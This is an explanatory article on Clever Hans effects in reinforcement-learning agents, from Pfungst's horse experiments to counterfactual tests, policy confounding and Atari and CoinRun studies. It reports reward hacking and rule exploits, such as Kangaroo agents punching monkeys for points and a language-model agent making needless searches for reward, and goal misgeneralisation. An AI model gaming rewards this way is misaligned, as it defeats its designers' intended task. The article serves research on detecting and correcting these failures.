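# Clever Hans effects in reinforcement-learning agents, and finding them with relevance propagation and clustering

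## What a Clever Hans effect is in a trained agent

In machine learning, a Clever Hans effect occurs when a model or agent scores well by using a cue that merely accompanied success in training. The name comes from a horse, Hans, whose owner, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans appeared to add, read, spell and keep track of the calendar, tapping out answers with his hoof, but he got the answers by watching the person who asked. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the term to image classifiers and also examined agents that play Atari video games. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) still uses the term this way and includes reinforcement learning among the fields where the effect occurs.

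In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, watched the horse Hans for deliberate tricks and found none. It took no position on whether he could think. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then led a closer investigation from 13 October to 29 November, in which his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), the English translation of a book published in German in 1907, gives the results series by series.

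Pfungst began by varying who knew the answer. He showed Hans numeral cards that nobody else could see, and Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 out of 31 right. The two men then repeated each sum after learning the total, and Hans got 29 out of 31 right.

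Hans therefore depended on something around him, and Pfungst tested his senses to find out which one he was using. He fitted the horse with large blinders and had the questioner stand either in or out of view. Hans wore the blinders in both cases, so their discomfort could not explain a difference. He answered correctly in 2 of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. After setting a problem, the questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. At the right count the questioner's head jerked slightly upwards, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was doing this. Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave the same result.

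Pfungst's method carries over to machines with little change. The experimenter breaks the link between the cue and the right answer, keeps everything else the same, and measures performance. Pfungst broke the link both by removing the cue and by supplying it where it led to a wrong answer. His records also show that hiding a cue only some of the time can mislead. The blinders that von Osten first agreed to were too small. In 108 trials with them, Hans was right in 24% of the 25 trials where he could not see the questioner, 82% of the 44 where he could, and 72% of the 39 where nobody was sure. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as unseen. On that count, Hans was right about half the time without seeing the questioner, which would suggest that he did not need the cue.

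### Agents, rewards and Q-values

Hans learned by getting a bit of carrot or bread for each right answer. Reinforcement learning trains software in the same general way. At each step, the agent (the program that acts) receives a *state* describing its situation, picks an *action*, and receives a numerical *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. For Hans, the state was what he could see and hear, the actions were to tap again or to stop, and the reward was the carrot or bread.

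Many agents choose their actions using *Q-values*. *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu, Silver and colleagues, 2015) uses the standard definition, in which the Q-value of action *a* in state *s* is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes *a* now and follows its policy afterwards.

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. E is the average over the randomness in the game and the policy. An agent with accurate Q-values can take the action with the highest Q-value.

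A *deep Q-network* (DQN) is a neural network that estimates these values from the pixels of a game screen. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) presented an early version, which beat all previous methods on six Atari games and a human expert on three of them. According to *Playing Atari with Reinforcement Learning*, a page of notes on that work, the network reads four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels. It needs several frames because a single one does not show which way a ball is moving. The network computes one Q-value for each possible action from the 28,224 pixel values in the four frames.

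Training uses a *replay memory*, which in the design of Mnih and colleagues stores the state, action, reward and next state from every time step. The training procedure draws small random batches of these records and, for each record, moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. These updates spread the value of a reward backwards to the earlier choices that led to it.

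### The definition and the test

An agent shows a Clever Hans effect when its choices change in response to a cue that is not part of what the task requires. A coloured border that appeared at every reward does not produce the effect if the agent acts the same without it. The ball in Breakout constantly changes the agent's choices, but this is not a Clever Hans effect because the task is to return the ball.

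A cue is *spurious* if it is not part of the task but was correlated with success in training. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines this formally. A subset of the input features is relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and any correlation between a feature outside that subset and the target is spurious. In the survey's running example, a classifier has to sort birds into landbirds and waterbirds. The water behind a duck is a spurious feature if the classifier is supposed to use the bird itself, and a relevant one if it is supposed to use the habitat. The pictures are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell which features are spurious from the data alone, without a statement of the intended task.

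Whether the cue changes the agent's choices is a matter for experiment. Divide the state into the task features x and the cue. For an action a, the *counterfactual test* computes

Δ(a, x) = P(a | x, cue present) − P(a | x, cue absent)

where P is the rate at which the agent takes the action, and x is identical in both terms. Pathak and colleagues describe counterfactual testing of models in the same spirit: alter one factor, or a few, and hold everything else constant. Take an invented case. A warehouse robot should turn left when the label on its parcel names a left-hand shelf, and in training a yellow sticker happened to lie on the floor on most of those runs. A tester prepares 200 pairs of states that differ only in the sticker. The robot turns left in 90% of the states with the sticker and in 15% of those without it, so Δ averages 0.75. A robot that went by the label alone would score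 close to zero. Pfungst's trial with the large blinders has the same form, with right answers in place of a single action, and his difference was 83 percentage points.

An agent's actions affect which states it reaches next, so two runs from the same state stop being comparable after the first choice on which they differ. For a clean test, the tester therefore returns to the same saved states and compares single choices with and without the cue, since comparing whole games also measures everything that followed from those choices. A DQN that always takes the action with the highest Q-value chooses a given action at a rate of 0 or 1 in any one state, so the tester has to average over many states or measure how far the Q-values move. The cue must be removed from all four stacked frames, or the edit produces a flicker that was absent from training. Even a consistent edit can produce an unfamiliar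 picture, and the agent's behaviour may change for that reason alone. One control is to erase a patch of the same size elsewhere on the screen.

A result of zero shows only that the agent did not rely on that one cue in the states tested. An agent may use the task features when they are easy to see and rely on the cue when they are not, in which case Δ is small in easy states and large in hard ones. A tester with no particular cue in mind can change things that should not matter and check whether performance changes. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* credits this "method of irrelevant transformations" to Sturm, who applied it to music-recognition systems by, for example, slightly equalising the sound.

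### Four neighbouring failures

Suppose a game gives an agent a point each time it drops litter into a bin, and the agent learns to keep emptying and refilling the bin. This is a *rule exploit*. The designers did not want it, but the agent is responding to litter and bins, which are what the game is about, and the trick works as long as the rules stay the same. Unlike a Clever Hans effect, a rule exploit needs no spurious cue, but writers often treat the two as the same. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe both an Atari Pinball agent that scored by nudging the table and a classifier that recognised horse pictures by a source tag as doing what humans would call cheating. Pathak and colleagues list reward hacking, a common name for exploits of this kind, among the causes of the Clever Hans effect. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A rule exploit calls for changing the rules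 or the reward, whereas a spurious cue calls for training or editing that breaks the agent's dependence on it.

*Goal misgeneralisation* is closer to a Clever Hans effect. Suppose an agent learns to steer a ferry to the pier where passengers are waiting, which in training was always the easternmost pier. When the passengers wait at a western pier instead, the agent still steers around the sandbanks but docks at the easternmost pier, where nobody is waiting. It remains competent but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. Such an agent may well depend on a spurious cue, so both descriptions can be true of it. But a Clever Hans effect concerns which inputs the agent's choices depend on, and an agent that loses its cue may not pursue any coherent goal. Hans, for example, tapped 14 for an 8 and 17 for a 10 when the questioner did not know the number on the card.

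*Causal confusion* is a learning error in which the learner takes a correlate or an effect of the right action for its cause. Suppose an agent learns to run a boiler from recordings of a human operator, who opens a valve when the pressure rises. A lamp is lit while the valve is open. Because the two coincide almost perfectly in the recordings, the agent learns to hold the valve open when the lamp is on. When it runs the boiler alone, the lamp never comes on and the valve stays shut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes the general pattern as a chain A → B → C, in which predicting B from C works well until something sets B directly. The agent shows a Clever Hans effect on the recordings, where it scores well, but not at the boiler, because its failure on the first day makes it clear that it hasn't learned the task.

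*Overfitting* is the easiest of the four to tell apart. An agent that has memorised the button presses for fifty training levels will fail on a fifty-first from the same level generator. A Clever Hans effect will go undetected in this test if the generator puts the cue into the fresh levels too. Pathak and colleagues make the general point that when training and test data come from the same distribution, they share the same biases, so testing does not reveal the model's reliance on them.

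### A cue that never fails

The definition is harder to apply when the cue is perfectly reliable. Suppose an agent has to stop a factory press whenever a hand is in the way. In every factory where the agent will ever run, a separate sensor turns on a warning light in exactly those cases. The agent relies on the light and ignores the hand, and it never makes a mistake.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that a cue can be spurious even when its correlation with the target is exactly one. It criticises an earlier definition, by Ye and colleagues, that reserves the word "spurious" for features that do not predict the target. It also allows that some spurious correlations exist in the world and do not come from careless sampling. For example, waterbirds are found on water more often than landbirds are.

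That seems right for the press. If the task is to stop for hands, a tester who switches the light off and leaves a hand in place will find that the agent does not stop. The agent depends on the light whether or not anyone runs this test. A perfectly reliable light prevents the harm, but the safety of the press then depends on a guarantee about lamps and sensors in every future factory, and nobody can verify that guarantee by studying the agent or its training data. If the owners instead want a machine that stops at a warning light, responding to the light is the task, and there is no Clever Hans effect. The same was true of Hans. A trainer who wants a horse to stop at a nod wants it to watch for the nod, and Pfungst remarks that a circus would have added nothing new to Hans's training except the whip.

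### Why total reward cannot show the effect

If the label and the sticker always agree in training, a warehouse robot policy that goes by the label and one that goes by the sticker choose the same action in every state that occurs. They visit the same states and collect the same reward, so no amount of further scoring in that warehouse can tell them apart. If the sticker is occasionally wrong, the policies do differ in reward, but the difference can be too small to detect amid the ordinary variation between episodes. Lapuschkin and colleagues observed in practice that the usual performance measures, including total reward, failed to distinguish sound strategies from unsound ones.

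*Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* (Beran, 2012) states the rule that animal researchers drew from Hans, which is that a person who knows the answer must not both ask the question and score the response. An agent that runs only in its training environment is in much the same position as Hans with a questioner who knew the answer, because the cue is always present.

An agent can also score low elsewhere without having a Clever Hans effect, because a new level may simply be harder, or a change of colours may upset a network that never used a spurious cue. Reward becomes informative when the game stays the same and only the cue is moved. Hans was right 98% of the time when his questioners knew the number on the card, and more tests of that kind would not have revealed that he was relying on cues from them.

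## Why training on reward lets an agent depend on the wrong cue

Training, like scoring, uses only reward. As long as the label and the sticker agree, a warehouse robot earns the same reward whichever one it follows, so training does not favour the label over the sticker.

This is a problem of underdetermination, meaning that several policies fit the training data but would behave differently in other situations. Training produces one of them, and which one depends on factors that have little to do with the task, such as the network's initial weights, its architecture, and the path taken by the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). An agent can therefore come to depend on a spurious cue even when its designers specified the reward correctly.

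### A predictor with two inputs

In the Atari game Pong the opponent's paddle constantly follows the ball, as Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out. A stripped-down version of that situation shows how an optimiser chooses between cues. A predictor has to output the ball's height b, measured from the middle of the screen. It has two inputs, the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle, and in training the paddle's height always equals b. The predictor multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

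prediction = w₁ × ball + w₂ × paddle

In training, both inputs equal b, so the squared error on a frame is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²b². Any two weights that add up to 1 give zero error. Gradient descent reduces the error in small steps, and how far each weight moves depends on the slope of the error with respect to that weight. The slope is 2b²(w₁ + w₂ − 1) for both weights, so if both start at zero, they rise together and stop at 0.5 each.

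If the paddle signal is instead three times as large, the second input is 3b. This could happen in a network that reads pixels, because a paddle covers more of them than a ball. The error becomes (w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)²b², and its slope is three times as steep for the paddle's weight as for the ball's, so the paddle's weight grows three times as fast. Training stops when w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 with w₂ = 3w₁, which gives weights of 0.1 for the ball and 0.3 for the paddle. The ball then contributes 0.1b to the prediction and the paddle contributes 0.3 × 3b = 0.9b, or 90% of the total.

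A tester can separate the predictors by holding the paddle at zero while the ball moves. The table gives the results for a ball 40 pixels above the middle.

| Predictor | Ball weight | Paddle weight | Prediction in training | Prediction with paddle at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the ball only | 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Trained, equal signals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| Trained, paddle signal tripled | 0.1 | 0.3 | 40 | 4 |

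All three have zero training error. Gradient descent from zero never reaches the ball-only predictor, because on a linear problem like this it ends at the error-free solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is 1 for the ball-only predictor, 0.5 for the second and 0.1 for the third. A penalty on large weights, a common defence against overfitting, would not help because it favours the same solutions. The result also depends on the starting weights. With equal signals, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so a predictor that starts at 0 for the ball and 0.6 for the paddle ends at 0.2 and 0.8.

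Deep networks are not linear, but recent theory supports the same conclusion. Researchers often attribute shortcuts to the simplicity of the spurious feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) links that simplicity to the largest eigenvalue of the feature's covariance, which measures how much the feature varies along its main direction. Tripling the paddle signal raises this quantity ninefold. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network with one hidden layer that has to learn "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Neither input alone predicts the answer, but a spurious feature in the data does. This feature competes with the real rule during training and eventually suppresses it, and it always dominates when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible. Both papers study supervised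 learning, in which the data are fixed in advance.

### Observational overfitting

The same argument carries over to agents. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a formal set-up in which the game stays the same and only its appearance changes. The agent does not receive the underlying state s. In level θ it receives the observation

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

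The function f produces features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the positions of the character and the monsters. The function g_θ produces features whose relation to the state changes from level to level, such as scenery, and h combines the two sets of features. Within one level, the scenery can carry as much information about the state as the character does. An agent overfits observationally when it relies on features from g_θ and fails in levels with a different θ.

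One study trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where the background slides backwards as the character runs forwards. It rewarded horizontal progress and tested the agents on 11 other levels. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer, the clouds and the background textures. An agent that received only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When the scoreboard was blacked out during training, mean reward on the unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. Training with the scoreboard visible had therefore made the agents perform worse on unseen levels. However, retraining without a cue does not measure how much a finished agent's choices depend on it. That would take a counterfactual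 test.

To get exact results, Song and colleagues used the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the state changes linearly and the cost is quadratic. By default, each observation held 100 numbers from stable features, which are the same in every level, and 1,000 from features specific to the level. With a single training level, a policy can put a share α of its weight on the stable features and 1 − α on the level's own features, and every value of α gives the same cost. In a one-step version with m training levels whose backgrounds do not overlap, their formulas give the stable features a weight of m/(m + 1) and each level's background a weight of 1/(m + 1) when training starts from zero. These weights add up to 1 in every training level, so the policy is perfect there. In a new level only the stable features help, so the policy makes half of the right correction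 after one training level, 90% after nine and 99% after ninety-nine. Random starting weights add a further error, part of which gradient descent cannot remove.

Architecture also affects the outcome. In the regulator problem, extra linear layers narrowed the gap between training and new levels, although they did not let the network represent any new policies. Song and colleagues also trained a range of image networks on 100 levels of CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. Among networks with a full training score of 10, test scores ranged from about 3 to 6.5. CoinRun levels differ in layout as well as appearance, so spurious cues account for only part of that spread. In a cleaner comparison, three networks received only the background features, so they could succeed only by memorising each level. The smallest network memorised 30 levels but not 50, the middle one memorised 2 but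 not 5, and the largest could not memorise 2.

### Copying an expert and learning from reward

An agent can also learn from recordings of an expert, as the boiler controller did. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action A^t from the state X^t at the same moment. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a formal analysis of what goes wrong. Only some parts of the state cause the expert's action. The previous state and action, written Z^t = [X^(t−1), A^(t−1)], influence everything in the current state, so the other parts can still correlate with what the expert does next. The paper's example is a dashboard light that comes on with the brake, which works like the boiler's lamp. An expert who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so the light predicts braking very well, and a cloned driver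 can learn to brake only when the light is on.

The tests used two versions of five tasks: MountainCar, in which a car has to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the confounded version, the learner also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number or as a symbol printed on the screen. In the original version, random noise replaced the number, or the screen stayed as it was. Both learners had the same architecture and demonstrations, and both predicted the expert's actions on unseen recordings with almost no error. When the learners performed the tasks themselves, the confounded ones needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, the confounded learner predicted the expert's actions better than the original learner did, but played worse.

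The researchers planted the cue in those tasks, but they also cite driving results from Wang and colleagues in which it arose naturally. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. When driving, however, the network with past positions covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had more interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although these counts varied widely. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats this as a widespread special case, the "copycat problem", in which the imitator uses the previous action as its cue.

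Learning from reward differs from imitation because the agent acts on its own policy during training. A driver that braked only when the brake light was on would never begin to brake. It would crash and lose reward, so training would move it away from that policy. De Haan and colleagues used this difference to repair their imitators. They trained one network to act on any subset of the inputs, ran it with different subsets, and kept the subset that earned the most reward. On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of episodes were enough to find the true causes and come close to the performance of the original learners. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which also lets the learner act during training, did about equally well with and without the extra cue, but it needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper.

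An agent that acts during training learns not to depend on cues that fail once it chooses its own actions, but it can still depend on cues that hold as long as it keeps to its usual behaviour.

### Cues that the agent creates

Unlike a classifier, an agent influences which inputs it receives, because its policy determines which states it visits. As the policy settles, the agent visits a narrower range of states, and features that were independent at the start of training can become perfectly correlated. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this *policy confounding*. In their Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, then earns +1 for reaching the goal of the same colour or −1 for reaching the other. While its route varies, it must remember the signal. But once it always takes the upper path after one colour and the lower path after the other, it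 can tell from its location which signal it received, so it can forget the colour and still reach the right goal.

Their definition compares two quantities. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the agent retains. Policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same kind of inequality holds for what happens next. The left side is the reward in the matching states that the policy actually visits. The right side covers all states that match Φ(s), however the agent got there. At the green goal the left side is +1, because the trained agent only goes there after a green signal. The right side can be +1 or −1.

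Suau and colleagues tested trained agents in a maze with a patch of ice that pushed them from one path to the other. All the resulting positions were possible in the original maze. Some agents were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's experience. Their reward in the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as they committed to their preferred paths. DQN agents with a replay memory of 100,000 steps kept choosing correctly because the memory still held experience from earlier, more varied policies. With a memory of 10,000 steps, their performance also fell. The researchers built these tiny mazes to expose the problem, so the results establish the mechanism but don't show how common it is in larger tasks.

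Late rewards give the agent more opportunities to pick up the wrong cues. Suppose an agent always runs the same route and gets a single reward of 1 at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, the correct value is 0.55 when the reward is 60 steps away and 0.90 when it is 10 steps away. A network can predict both values from an on-screen clock without using the road, and its estimates stay right until something delays the agent. The Sonic timer is one such cue. A reward at the end also covers a whole series of actions, so it can reinforce actions that served no purpose. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Spurious Tool Use* that a language-model agent may run a needless web search, ignore the result and still earn full reward for a correct answer.

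*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) explains how the update rule can strengthen or weaken such habits. In its Key2Door task, the agent picks up a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. When the agent reaches location 6, next to the door, it has the key 83.2% of the time under a completely random policy and 99.9% of the time under a policy that takes the best action 90% of the time. Moving right from there has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. If the training procedure scales each update by the Q-value, every visit with the key makes moving right more likely, while a visit without the key has no effect because its update is zero. The agent therefore learns to move right at location 6 whether or not it has the key.

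As a remedy, Suau analyses training on the *advantage*, which is the Q-value minus the average value of the states that look the same to the agent. Under the 90% policy, moving right has an advantage of 0.006 with the key and −0.994 without it, so one rare mistake outweighs more than 150 ordinary successes. In three small mazes, PPO agents trained on advantages coped with unfamiliar starting points and detours, while agents trained on Q-values did not. However, most PPO software rescales the advantages within each batch, which removes the effect. Suau suggests this explains the failures in the earlier experiments. He draws no conclusion about more complex tasks.

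### Does varied training data solve the problem?

The main objection to this account is that its examples use perfect correlations, which varied training data would break. This is right in principle. If the paddle is away from the ball in any appreciable share of frames, a predictor that relies on the paddle makes errors, and training corrects it. Only the predictor that uses the ball alone then has zero error.

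Training can be slow to stop relying on the paddle. Suppose the two signals are equally large, and the paddle matches the ball in 98% of frames and sits at an unrelated height in the rest. Gradient descent from zero first brings the weights close to 0.5 each, as before, which cuts the average squared error to about 1% of its starting value. The weights then move from 0.5 each to 1 for the ball and 0 for the paddle 99 times more slowly, because only the frames where the two signals differ drive this change. If training stops when the error reaches 1% of its starting value, the predictor still gives the paddle about half the weight.

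*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for agents. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. Let α be the share of training levels in which going to the corner is clearly the wrong policy, and let the total reward in each level be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always goes to the corner then falls short of the best possible average reward by at most α. Real training stops some distance ε short of that best average, so if α is no larger than ε, the corner policy is among the acceptable results. The theorem shows only that training can end there; whether it does again depends on the optimiser. In the paper's experiments in generated grid worlds, the failure did occur under domain randomisation, the standard practice of training on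 levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

The variation also has to affect the cue. A thousand new mazes leave α at zero if the cheese is always in the corner. Random actions by the agent do not always solve the problem either. When Suau and colleagues replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones, PPO agents kept their performance in the icy T-Maze, but the noise was not enough in Key2Door. This may be because even an agent that moves entirely at random usually has the key when it reaches the door, as the 83.2% figure shows.

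If the designers already know which features are spurious, they can withhold them. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test that compares a PPO agent given four relevant and eight spurious features with one that never observes the spurious ones. When nobody knows the cue, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by *regret*, the difference between the reward the agent earns and the best it could have earned in that level. An adversary looks for the levels with the most regret, so an agent that ignores the cheese soon faces mazes with the cheese far from the corner. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward under any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes that the level generator can produce levels that expose the wrong cue, that the reward is correct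 in those levels, and that the adversary finds the worst levels, although a weaker adversary loosens the guarantee only gradually. In their experiments, current regret-based methods were better than domain randomisation at avoiding the corner policy, but sometimes still produced it.

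## Experiments that break or plant a cue

Agents trained on Pong track the ball through the opponent's paddle, much as the predictor in the invented example did. Delfosse and colleagues found this by chance in 2024 while building agents whose decisions people can understand. Nobody had planted the cue, and researchers had been training agents on Pong for more than ten years.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

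SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents) process a game in stages. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. A fixed set of functions then computes relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network, trained with PPO, chooses actions from these numbers. An algorithm called VIPER converts the trained network into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests ending in an action. In Skiing, for example, one branch steers right when the horizontal distance to the left flag exceeds 15 pixels.

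In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position. To find out why this worked, the researchers had a random agent play 100,000 frames and recorded the positions every ten frames. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle the steadier signal.

A mistake found in a readable tree may not occur in ordinary networks, so the researchers also tested agents that learn from pixels. They trained three pixel agents and three SCoBots for 20 million frames. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. The pixel agents averaged 16.4 and the SCoBots 17.2. The researchers then made the opponent invisible without changing how it played. Both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play,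 which scores about −20.7. Importance maps of the pixel agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they did not reveal the problem.

An invisible opponent also makes every frame look different from those in training, which alone could disrupt a network. A version of the game called LazyEnemy avoids this by keeping the opponent visible and freezing it only while the ball is travelling towards the agent, which is when the agent has to decide where to go. Pfungst did something similar to Hans when he stayed bent forward past the right count. In both tests, the cue is still there but leads to the wrong answer. A frozen opponent is no harder to beat, so a fall in score cannot come from a harder game.

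*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents from six training algorithms on LazyEnemy. Agents from five of them went from positive scores to scores between −13 and −18. DQN agents, for example, fell from 19 to −15. Agents trained with the sixth, IMPALA, went from 9 to 6, and the uncertainty intervals of those scores overlap. Dependence on the opponent's paddle is therefore common across algorithms but not inevitable, although the IMPALA agents were weaker than most in ordinary Pong. A stricter test than comparing whole-game scores would be to place the opponent's paddle at chosen heights in saved states and record where the agent moves.

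To remove the dependence, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained new SCoBots. These averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play against an invisible opponent. A player could in principle use the opponent's position to aim, but the new agents won without it by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach.

The remedy was simple because the opponent was a separate, named input that could be deleted, and a pixel network has no such input. A person also had to read the tree and recognise that the paddle was the wrong thing to follow. The object lists came from the game's memory, which gives almost perfect positions. When the researchers simulated a poorer extractor that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the others by a few pixels, object-based networks still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

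Kangaroo also shows that the remedy has to fit the failure. A mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Deleting an input would not help, because the agents are exploiting the game's rules. After the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the joey, the agents completed the level.

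### Simplified versions of other Atari games

LazyEnemy is part of HackAtari, a collection that alters games by overwriting values in the console's memory. Blüml and colleagues used HackAtari to see whether the problem extends beyond Pong. They tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained only on the original games, mostly for 200 million frames.

A harder game can lower anybody's score, so the researchers concentrated on changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty alone. To check that the changes didn't make the games harder, they recruited about 130 people online. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. People scored higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, while the agents mostly scored lower. IMPALA agents lost more than half their score in 10 of the 15 games, and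 the other pixel-based agents did worse. The table gives some of the scores before and after the change.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes after its return | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout: all bricks red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing: the agent's boxer red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
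| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo: monkeys and coconuts disabled | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The scores show that the agents are brittle, but several of the failures have other plausible explanations. For example, an agent that exploits the rules of Kangaroo by earning its points from punching monkeys would also score 0 once the monkeys are removed.

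In Breakout, red bricks make little difference to the PPO agents, but a red paddle and ball ruin their play. The agents may be following the right objects but recognising them by their brightness. A result from Boxing supports this reading. An agent that received only masks marking the objects' positions scored 96 whether or not its boxer was red, which suggests that the pixel agents had sound tactics but lost track of the boxer when it was red.

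In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. The PPO agents did badly when all the cars stopped, but they scored 39, better than in the original game, when the cars stopped at the edge of the screen. The agents may have learned to wait for cars to pass, and then waited for cars that never moved. If so, they generalised poorly but did not rely on a spurious cue, because cars are part of the task.

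Space Invaders is a better candidate for a Clever Hans effect. Moving the shields by a single pixel, which people often fail to notice, cut the DQN agents' score from 4,173 to 1,314, even though a shield's exact column has almost nothing to do with playing well. The PPO agents scored 1,406 before the same change and 1,533 after it, so two algorithms trained on the same game can differ in whether they depend on the shields' exact position.

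Part of the gap between people and the agents reflects people's ability to adapt on the spot. People always played the variation last, after up to half an hour of practice, and could go on learning while they played it. The agents' networks did not change during the tests.

SCoBots lost the least performance overall, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes had very little effect on object-based agents, but most gameplay changes still lowered their performance. Agents that receive a scene as a list of objects can still learn to depend on the wrong cue, although the list makes this easier to find, as in Pong.

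### A coin that always lies at the end

An experimenter who plants a cue during training, such as a hint pixel or a fixed place for the reward, knows what to move afterwards, whereas someone testing a finished agent on a standard game has to guess which feature to alter. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used a planted cue in CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

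The researchers trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a few routes. They then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation based on a spurious cue, because reaching the end of the level is not part of the task.

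The success rate alone would hide much of this, because an agent that runs to the right picks up many coins by accident. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava, not because it sought out the coin. To account for accidental successes, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin a little less often than that rate would predict, so the coin may have had some influence.

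PPO trains an *actor*, which chooses the actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. To test the critic, the researchers compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. To test the actor, they made the wall at the end permeable. The actor walked through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate typically peaked just in front of it.

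The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, so the agent depended on two different cues. A tester who looked only at the value estimates would have misidentified what drove the actions. This mistake cannot occur with a DQN, because it chooses actions using the same Q-values that estimate the reward.

Langosco and colleagues built related tests from other games. In one, they trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is an error only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training data are consistent with either goal.

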